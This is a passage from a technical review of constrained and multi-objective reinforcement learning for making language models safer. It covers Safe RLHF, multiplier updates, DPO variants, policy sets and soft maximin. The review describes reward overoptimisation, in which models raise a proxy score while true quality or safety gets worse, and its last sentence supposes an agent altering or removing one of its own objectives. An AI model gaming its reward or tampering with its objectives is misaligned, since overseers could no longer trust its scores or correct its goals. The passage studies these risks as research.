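$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big)\right]$$

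The first term of the cost model's loss ranks the answers. The second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if each answer were compared with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. A cost of 2 then corresponds to an 88% chance that the answer is unsafe. This zero point makes it possible to set a threshold. In the first round, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.5% of pairs correctly.

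Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every answer below zero. They found that hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead, with a threshold of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. An average cost of −3 doesn't show how many answers are harmful. If 10% of the answers were clearly unsafe, with a cost of +6, and the rest had a cost of −4, the average would still be −3.

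The multiplier changes by a factor rather than by a fixed amount:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,e^{\alpha\lambda g}$$

where $g$ is the constraint error and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an error of 1, a multiplier of 5 rises to 6.11, while one of 0.5 rises only to 0.51. The multiplier never reaches zero, but once it is small it takes a long time to recover. The update also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so the weights on helpfulness and safety always add up to one, much as in Roy and colleagues' video game experiments.

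### What Safe RLHF achieved

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. After three rounds of training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

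These figures measure the whole procedure, so the fall to 2.45% can't show how much the multiplier contributed. Each round also included newly labelled answers, and before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues addressed that more directly by using $R-wC$ as a composite reward with seven fixed values of $w$. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B.

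| Fixed weight on cost | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness |
| 1 and 2 | Better balance, but smaller gains than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness |

The fixed-weight models also learned from separate scores for helpfulness and harm, so the experiment tests whether adjusting the weight helps when the labels are already separate. The results support adjusting it with a multiplier, but the experiment tried no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The runs may also have differed in the strength of the KL penalty. In Safe RLHF's formula, this penalty doubles relative to $R-\lambda C$ when the multiplier rises from 1 to 3, and a fixed-weight run wouldn't necessarily have the same penalty.

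### Why a fixed weight could work here

The delivery robot's best policy was an equal mix of Short and Long, and no fixed weight could single it out. The KL penalty removes this obstacle for language models. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a given multiplier is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each multiplier has exactly one best policy, and that policy is usually random.

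Suppose the delivery robot starts from an equal mix of Short and Long and is trained with such a penalty, and disturbance has zero weight. Its probability of taking Short becomes $\sigma((4-0.1w)/\beta)$, which falls gradually as the collision weight $w$ rises. With $\beta=1$, every weight from 40 to about 51 meets both limits. With $\beta=0.1$, the range shrinks to between 40 and 41.1, and without the penalty it disappears.

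If training solves the penalised problem exactly, some fixed weight does as well as a multiplier. Safe RLHF's advantage must then come from finding a suitable weight without a search, or from changing the weight during training. Some later methods make use of the fact that a fixed weight can be enough. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes earlier work by Huang and others that calculates the best multiplier from an explicit formula and then trains the model once with that value.

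### Models that also see images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. The ordinary multiplier update could make these models collapse, so the paper caps the multiplier. In the training run it describes, the multiplier quickly rose to the cap and stayed there, acting as a fixed weight, while unsafe answers became rarer. It then oscillated and finally fell to zero.

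The paper tests three trained models on five benchmarks, using GPT-4o to compare each model's answers before and after training. In all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons on both safety and helpfulness. The paper reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The helpfulness figure matches the result for LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose average helpfulness win rate of 67.1% is 34.3% higher than an even 50%. These percentages therefore describe win rates, and harmful answers may have fallen by a different amount.

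Training for safety alone could make a model much safer than training with safety as a constraint. On the Safe RLHF-V researchers' own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of safety comparisons after PPO with only the safety signal, compared with 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V. This is to be expected, since only the first method makes safety the objective.

Ji and colleagues also fixed the multiplier at several values on Qwen2-VL-7B. Helpfulness and safety depended heavily on the value, and the model produced gibberish at extreme values. When the multiplier could adjust, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both ended near 70% regardless of its starting value. This agrees with the Safe RLHF comparison, although GPT-4o judged the answers and the paper shows the results only as curves.

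Separate signals need more labels, and the safety signal was harder to learn. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Cost model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.2% | 54.5% |
| 15,000 | 84.5% | 79.3% |
| 30,000 | 86.3% | 80.4% |

With 5,000 pairs, the cost model was barely better than a coin toss. A multiplier based on it would respond mostly to noise.

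### Constraints without a separate cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory. Du and colleagues train only two models by building on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons between responses.

DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward alone, then

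$$\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\pi_r(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z_r(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The remaining expression contains only the language model's own probabilities, which training can adjust to fit the annotators' choices.

With a constraint, the developer wants the best policy for $R-\lambda C$, but nobody has compared answers on that combination. The annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately. Du and colleagues get round this in two steps. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives $\pi_r$. They then write the cost in terms of the two policies and put it into the formula for the harm comparisons. The starting model cancels, and the probability that annotators find answer $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ becomes

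$$\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)}\right]\right)$$

Fitting $\pi$ to the harm comparisons makes it less likely than the helpful model to give answers that people judged harmful. With a larger $\lambda$, $\pi$ must depart further from the helpful model to explain the same judgements. Comparisons alone don't set a zero point for the cost, so any rule that adjusts $\lambda$ from an average cost needs another measurement of safety.

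Du and colleagues prove limits on how much reward their method loses and how far it exceeds the threshold. They claim state-of-the-art results on a safety dataset and a truthfulness dataset, but say the method performs comparably to P-SACPO, an earlier method that also trains two models. Its lower memory use is therefore the clearer advantage, especially for a developer who already has a helpful model and can skip the first step.

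Other research focuses on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. Oscillating multipliers create a related problem, because a developer releases a single model rather than an average of the models from a training run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes guarantees for the final model as an open question and proposes a modified multiplier method to provide them.

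*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its method converges without fitting a reward model. It also treats a conversation as a continuing process, whereas Safe RLHF handles one exchange at a time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that algorithms of this kind gather feedback by running slightly altered versions of the model. It therefore also requires that, with high probability, every version used during training meets all the harmlessness constraints. This requirement matters more when real users or paid annotators read the answers than when an automatic judge does.

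### When a score stops tracking quality

A reward model only approximates what people want. As training pushes its score up, the language model's answers usually improve at first and then get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimisation in composite rewards that combine several reward models.

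Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using a reward with two components. One component measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An evaluation score, which averaged other text measures, stood in for human judgement. When the researchers used PPO to maximise either component alone, the evaluation score, averaged over five runs, rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

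The turning points also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores, and its highest point was at different component values from the two separate turning points. A made-up formula shows why this matters. Suppose two components have scores $a$ and $b$, and true quality is

$$a(2-a)+b(2-b)-ab$$

If $b$ is 0, quality peaks at $a=1$, and if $a$ is 0, it peaks at $b=1$. Setting both to 1 gives a quality of only 1, the same as using one component alone at that level. The best combination is $a=b=2/3$, which gives 1.33. A developer who tested each component separately would therefore set both too high.

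Fixed weights can't hold a reward component at a chosen level, because each weight keeps rewarding further increases. Moskovitz and colleagues use the chosen levels as constraint thresholds and weight the components with multipliers that change during training. A constraint can also require a component to equal its level. Its multiplier may then become negative, so training rewards the component below the level and penalises it above. They report that this kept each component in its useful range and improved the evaluation score.

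Finding the levels requires some access to true quality. One method fits the surface to several complete training runs, and the other searches for the levels during a single run. Both need repeated evaluations, which would be expensive with human judges.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the approach on Alpaca-7B with one reward model at a time, using a larger model to provide the "true" scores. The constraint kept the reward close to its threshold, but the true score continued to change, and training was unstable, as is typical with multipliers.

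A reward model can give two answers the same score for different reasons and be right about only one of them. Dai, Chen and colleagues divided answers into two groups, those in which every word fragment was plausible given the reward model's training data and those that contained an unfamiliar fragment. The reward model ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly in the first group and 58.1% in the second, and answers with unfamiliar fragments became more common as training went on. Their method penalises unfamiliar fragments directly and achieved the highest true score in their tests.

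They didn't test interacting components, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about interactions. But it weakens the case for treating a threshold on a score as a limit on what the score measures. In Safe RLHF, for example, a model's predicted cost could stay at −3 while its answers become harmful in ways the cost model doesn't recognise. Han's calibration corrected a scorer's bias on one set of answers, whereas here the answers move away from the data on which the scorer was reliable.

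### Adding the scores with equal weights

A much simpler design can also make a model safer. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one scoring model to rate answers from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They combined the four ratings, equally weighted, into one reward and used GRPO to train three Qwen-2.5 models on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the ratings on 1,000 held-out prompts before and after training.

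| Model size | Safety | Meaningfulness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 |

All the ratings improved without a search for weights. One reason may be that the objectives hardly conflicted on these prompts. A polite refusal that suggests a safe alternative can score well on all four, just as the delivery robot would face no trade-off if the fastest route were also the safest.

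The scoring model that supplied the rewards also produced the ratings in the table, so some of the gain could be overoptimisation. A small human evaluation provides some evidence against this, as three annotators preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model in 72% of 100 comparisons and the original in 10%. Li and colleagues take the higher actionability ratings as a sign that the models didn't refuse too often. But the prompts were designed to provoke unsafe answers, so they are a poor test of how the models treat harmless requests.

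In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict only the combined score. The smallest language model then reached a safety rating of 0.72, but its meaningfulness rating fell by 0.02 and it refused slightly more often than necessary. With either scoring model, GRPO received a single number per answer. If both scoring models had been perfect, these numbers would have been identical, so the difference must come from prediction errors or chance. The result is weak evidence that separate labels can help even when training uses a composite reward, because the change was only 0.02 on one small model.

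Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't enforce a minimum level of safety. If the trained model had failed a final check on sensitive prompts, they would have raised the safety weight by hand and continued training.

### Rewards made from rules

Developers can also calculate parts of a reward with rules. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language-model agents, describes a weighted sum with a term for correct answers, a bonus for grounding answers in evidence, and penalties for cost and redundancy. This combined reward shaped the agent's behaviour better than rewarding correctness alone. But the model received the grounding bonus whether or not its answer was correct, and it often learned good habits more easily than it learned to answer well.

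If the grounding bonus is worth up to 0.3, an answer that scores 0.6 for correctness and gets the full bonus totals 0.9, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 and gets no bonus. Training then favours the less correct answer. In the GDPO experiments, giving the length reward only to correct answers avoided a similar problem. A safety version would reward helpfulness only when an answer passes every safety check, but this is the product reward and has the same weaknesses.

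Some composite rewards are derived from constrained problems. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to use new facts supplied in its prompt. It combines a task reward, two costs and their thresholds into a Lagrangian, then keeps both multipliers fixed while GRPO maximises it. The paper correctly says that this solves the inner half of the constrained problem, but only the outer half compares costs with thresholds, so the engineer still has to choose the multipliers.

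### Published practice at laboratories

Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, is an early example of a widely used model trained with separate scores. It had two reward models, which Li and colleagues say Meta balanced during PPO training. Dai and colleagues describe this approach as similar to a composite reward, because people have to adjust the balance between rewards and costs by hand. They also note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's work on attacking its own models describe using safety-related prompts during RLHF. Such prompts determine which situations a model practises on and can be used with either design. All three examples date from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how laboratories now combine safety and task rewards.

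## Changing priorities after training

A city may lower the permitted collision rate after a company has trained its delivery robot. How much of the training the company has to repeat depends on whether the robot learned from a single composite reward or from separate reward signals.

### What a composite reward leaves out

With both weights at 20, a robot trained on a composite reward learns scores of 8 for Short, 4 for Middle and 2 for Long. If the engineer raises the collision weight to 60, the correct scores become 4, 2 and 2. The robot has to learn these from the new reward because its old scores don't separate reward from costs. A robot with separate estimates can calculate them using the new weight.

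Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, argue that an agent trained on a single composite reward must discard its policy when the reward function changes. They concede that an agent with a model of its environment could keep the model. An engineer can also save some work by logging each cost separately, since the code already measures the costs to calculate the composite reward. The engineer can then calculate the new reward for every recorded trip, but not for routes the robot never tried.

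Even with separate critics, an agent in a longer task has to learn several policies in advance if it is to switch priorities without more training. A critic's cost estimate for a street is based on the robot following its current policy afterwards. If new weights make the robot take a safer turning further along, the old estimate for the street is too high.

Separate estimates also help explain a choice component by component, as in the vase and dog example, but the explanations are only as accurate as the critics. With PPO, a separate policy network picks the action, so the critics estimate the expected consequences of a choice but don't show how the network made it.

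### A stored set of policies

The obvious way to prepare for changing priorities is to train one policy for every combination of weights. If the weights are multiples of 0.2 that add up to one, this takes 6 policies for two objectives, 21 for three, 252 for six and 1,287 for nine.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train far fewer policies from scratch and use constraints to fill the gaps. Their method, C-MORL, works as follows:

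1. Train a few policies, each with its own fixed weights, and save copies along the way. Most of the simulated robots needed six initial policies, and a task with nine objectives needed nine.
2. Discard dominated policies and select about six of the rest, favouring those whose neighbours are furthest away.
3. Starting from each selected policy, improve one objective at a time while every other objective keeps at least 90% of its value at the previous step. Save the results and repeat the selection from time to time.
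4. When a user supplies new weights, calculate the weighted sum of each stored policy's average returns and use the policy with the highest.

The last step needs no training. With $n$ objectives, $N$ selected policies and $K$ extension steps, the third step takes $nKN$ updates. For $N=6$ and $K=100$, that is 1,800 updates with three objectives and 5,400 with nine. An older method, PG-MORL, includes a selection problem that takes on the order of $KN^{n-2}$ steps to solve exactly. With $N=6$, going from three objectives to nine multiplies that number of steps by 46,656.

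Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks, including walking robots and the heating of a large building. C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten, so its policies offered the best range of trade-offs by that measure. The next table shows how hypervolume depends on the number of stored policies. The units differ between rows.

| Task | Objectives | 20 policies | 50 policies | 100 policies | 200 policies | Best rival |
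|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3 | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.26 | 2.29 | 1.94 |
| Four-legged robot | 3 | 3.52 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.09 | 3.82 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 2.34 | 2.86 | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| Building | 9 | 7.64 | 7.93 | 7.93 | 7.93 | 7.28 |

More objectives don't always require more stored policies. Fifty policies were enough for the building, but the fruit-tree task, in which the agent picks a path to fruit with the right nutrients, needed 200 to match the best competing method. The training budget rose only from 1.5 million steps for two objectives to 2.5 million for nine. Starting with more policies didn't always help, because each got a smaller share of the budget. On a two-objective hopping task, starting with eleven policies gave a lower hypervolume than starting with six.

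The nine-objective result provides little evidence about users who care about all the objectives at once. The average score across users was 3.50 for C-MORL and 3.46 for the best rival, but the users' weights varied in steps of 0.5. That gives only 45 combinations, none with weight on more than two objectives.

C-MORL's constraints also aren't safety limits. The 90% rule is relative to the previous step, so after ten steps an objective could fall to 35% of its starting value. As printed, the rule also fails when returns are negative, as they are if a cost enters as a negative reward. A return of −10 would have to improve to −9, when it should be allowed to fall a little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the third step doesn't push policies far enough towards certain objectives, which leaves gaps.

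Röpke, Reymond and colleagues build policy sets in a similar way, by breaking the search into a sequence of constrained problems, each with one objective.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A single network can also cover many trade-offs. Before each training episode, the code draws random weights, gives them to the policy together with the state, and trains the policy to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards. After training, a user can enter any weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this approach, with multipliers as the weights.

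A single policy that takes the objective weights as input needs only one stored network, but that network has to learn every trade-off. Liu and colleagues point out that updates for different weights can interfere with each other, and that the space of weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives. When they tested one such policy, Q-Pensieve, on a four-legged robot with three objectives, many of the weights produced dominated behaviour, meaning that a user could do better on every objective with a policy trained for different weights.

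However, the C-MORL results don't support the broader claim that policies taking weights as input scale badly. On the nine-objective building task, three rival methods exceeded the 100-hour limit, and the paper classes all three as policy-set methods. The two rivals that finished, Q-Pensieve and CAPQL, both take weights as input. On a humanoid robot with two objectives, CAPQL's hypervolume was 3.30, close to C-MORL's 3.43, while Q-Pensieve's was only 0.90. The algorithm seems to matter at least as much as the choice between one policy and many.

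Both designs assume that users know their weights. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on language models, says that users seldom state explicit weights but expect a model to adapt as they interact with it. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) argue that a single fair policy trained for one fixed set of preferences fails to generalise to other users, so they train a set of fair policies instead.

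If the designer knows the objectives' order of importance but not their weights, extra objectives may add little learning time. Skalse and colleagues found that the learning time of their priority-order method grew less than proportionally as they added reward functions. However, they measured the time to learn one policy for one order.

### Learning which weights meet a threshold

Safety requirements usually come as thresholds, so someone has to find weights that produce a policy meeting them. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm called Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3). One part of the algorithm trains the policy for given weights, and the other learns which weights lead to a policy that meets the constraints. Multiplier training is a special case of LP3.

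Designers can choose each part separately, and Huang and colleagues report that some new combinations perform better than existing methods. One version learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for designers who don't know the exact threshold beforehand. It would suit a robot company that expects a collision limit between 0.02 and 0.05 but has to start training before the city sets it.

### A stricter collision limit

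Suppose the city sets the collision limit at 0.02. Since fewer collisions always mean more disturbance on these routes, a policy that meets this limit has a disturbance cost of at least 0.16. No policy can then meet both limits unless the owner raises the disturbance limit from 0.15 to 0.16.

With that change, the best policy takes Short on 20% of days and Long on 80%. Its reward is $0.2\times10+0.8\times6=6.8$, compared with 8 under the old limit. A mix of 40% Middle and 60% Long has the same costs but a reward of only 6.4.

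| Design | What the engineer changes | What the engineer has to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed composite reward | Weights | The policy, with a new training run for every choice of weights |
| Multipliers | Thresholds in the multiplier update | The multipliers and the policy, by resuming training |
| Separate estimates for each route | Thresholds in the choice rule | Three probabilities, without driving |
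| Policy set | Rule for picking a stored policy | The choice, from recorded averages |
| Policy with weights as input | Input weights | The weights, by measuring the costs they lead to |
| LP3 | Thresholds | The weights, and the policy if it can't already handle them |

With a composite reward, changing the weight doesn't help the engineer. The robot still switches from Short to Long at a collision weight of 40, and always taking Long exceeds even the relaxed disturbance limit. An engineer who saved both policies could mix them without more training.

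With multipliers and a step size of 300, each round on Short now raises the collision multiplier by 24, and each round on Long lowers it by 6. The robot eventually settles into four rounds of Long for every round of Short, which gives the right average. If the owner forgot to relax the disturbance limit, the multipliers would grow indefinitely, as they do whenever no policy can meet the limits.

The last three designs also need care. C-MORL picks a policy by weighted sum, which never favors the 20/80 mix over both Short and Long. The engineer should instead discard stored policies that break a limit and choose the remaining one with the highest reward. If none remains, a random mix of two stored policies may still meet the limits. With a policy that takes weights as input, the engineer can get the mix by entering a collision weight of 39 on a fifth of days and 41 on the others.

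### More weight for the worst-served objective

An agent that combines its estimates when it chooses an action can use a rule other than a weighted sum. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, transform each objective's estimate $x$ and then add up the results:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}$$

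Under the SFELLA function, gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count exponentially more. The table compares SFELLA with a plain sum and with maximin, which uses only the worst objective.

| Action | Task estimate | Safety estimate | Plain sum | Worst objective | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −2 | 7.0 | −2.0 | −4.09 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.43 |

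The plain sum picks A despite its poor safety. Maximin picks B, giving up four points on the task for 0.1 points of safety. SFELLA picks C.

However, the result depends on the units. If the safety estimates were a tenth as large, SFELLA would score A at 2.08 and C at 1.88, and the agent would pick A. So the designer still has to choose a scale for each objective, which amounts to choosing weights.

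In the first tests, agents in four small grid worlds had a task score and a score for side effects. In one world, an agent had to deliver two bottles and risked dropping and breaking them on the way. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an older rule that raises the safety score to a threshold before it raises the task score. The two ended up performing equally well in three of the four worlds. SFELLA did better during training in the bottle world. There, the older rule sometimes stopped improving at the task around episode 2,000, because every way of finishing it looked too risky while the agent was still exploring, and caught up only around episode 4,000.

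Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to cope better than the older rule when they multiplied the scores by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they rescaled the safety score, SFELLA beat the older rule in 5 of 16 cases and lost in 2, and they concluded that the results went against their prediction. The older rule was better overall in a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way.

In a separate test, an agent had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold, which didn't run down while it did other things. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas found that an agent using SFELLA collected more gold than one using MORE, an earlier function that levels off for large gains, with very little loss of the other resources. The test environments were all tiny, and the tests didn't include multipliers. SFELLA also has no threshold, so it can't hold collisions at 0.02.

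The transformation can apply to each step's reward instead of the long-run estimate. A gain of 3 followed by a loss of 3 adds up to zero, which SFELLA scores as 0. Transforming each step before adding gives −17.7, so an agent trained that way won't accept a serious loss now for an equal gain later. One of the researchers says such an agent also learns more slowly.

### Whether one reward is enough

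Policy sets and soft maximin are both relevant to the dispute over "Reward is Enough". In that paper, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, understand tides and even start a company. They regard maximising a single reward as the general problem, and methods for several objectives as specialised solutions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton, a co-author, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

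Vamplew and colleagues reply, in part, that weighted sums can't single out some policies, and the theorems on Markov rewards confirm this. A single reward could use a non-linear function instead, but Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that this is awkward for a threshold. Nobody knows whether the total meets the limit until the end of an episode, so the agent gets its reward only then and learns slowly. In a random environment, it also needs the running totals as part of its state.

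Even then, the function applies to each episode rather than to the average, so a limit of 0.05 would forbid the delivery robot from ever colliding and leave only Long. This is the best-supported part of the case against single rewards, because it rests on mathematics rather than predictions about future systems.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward fixes one set of priorities, while people's values can change quickly. An agent that learns from separate rewards can prepare for other priorities while it pursues the current ones. Separate rewards aren't enough for this by themselves, because multiplier training with one set of thresholds also produces only one policy. A policy that takes the reward weights as input still maximises one number, with the weights treated as part of the environment's state, so Silver and colleagues' theory could accommodate such an agent. However, the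 training code needs the separate rewards to calculate that number for each new set of weights.

In the comments on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, a reader asked whether their approach was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The reply was that their agent combines its separate value estimates when it chooses an action, not when it receives its reward. The reader suggested that this lets a person inspect the separate values and change the combining rule while the agent is running, which no single objective would allow, however complicated.

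Vamplew and colleagues begin their safety argument by comparing the pebble example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. They would add objectives for safety, law and ethics. But a composite reward can include penalties for violating any of these, so the example shows the danger of leaving objectives out, not of combining them into a single reward.

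Their stronger claim is that designers will make fewer mistakes with several simple rewards than with one complicated one, and correct them more easily. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns policies for many possible priorities, someone selects one, and an overseer reviews the outcome and the agent's explanation before adjusting the priorities.

A sceptical commenter on Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's post asked for an example of something useful that wasn't an obvious consequence of splitting the reward into channels. The reply repeated the arguments about specifying rewards, finding trade-offs and adapting to new values, but included no experiment. In the post, Vamplew and colleagues mention only that, in their work on side effects, finding a safe policy was sometimes much harder and slower with a single objective. They also acknowledge that learning from several objectives generally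 takes more computation, and that the extra computation grows as objectives are added.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert raise two further problems. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially as objectives are added, so an agent's behaviour may become harder to predict even if each value can be inspected. And if two objectives conflict strongly, an agent might gain by altering or removing one of its objectives.
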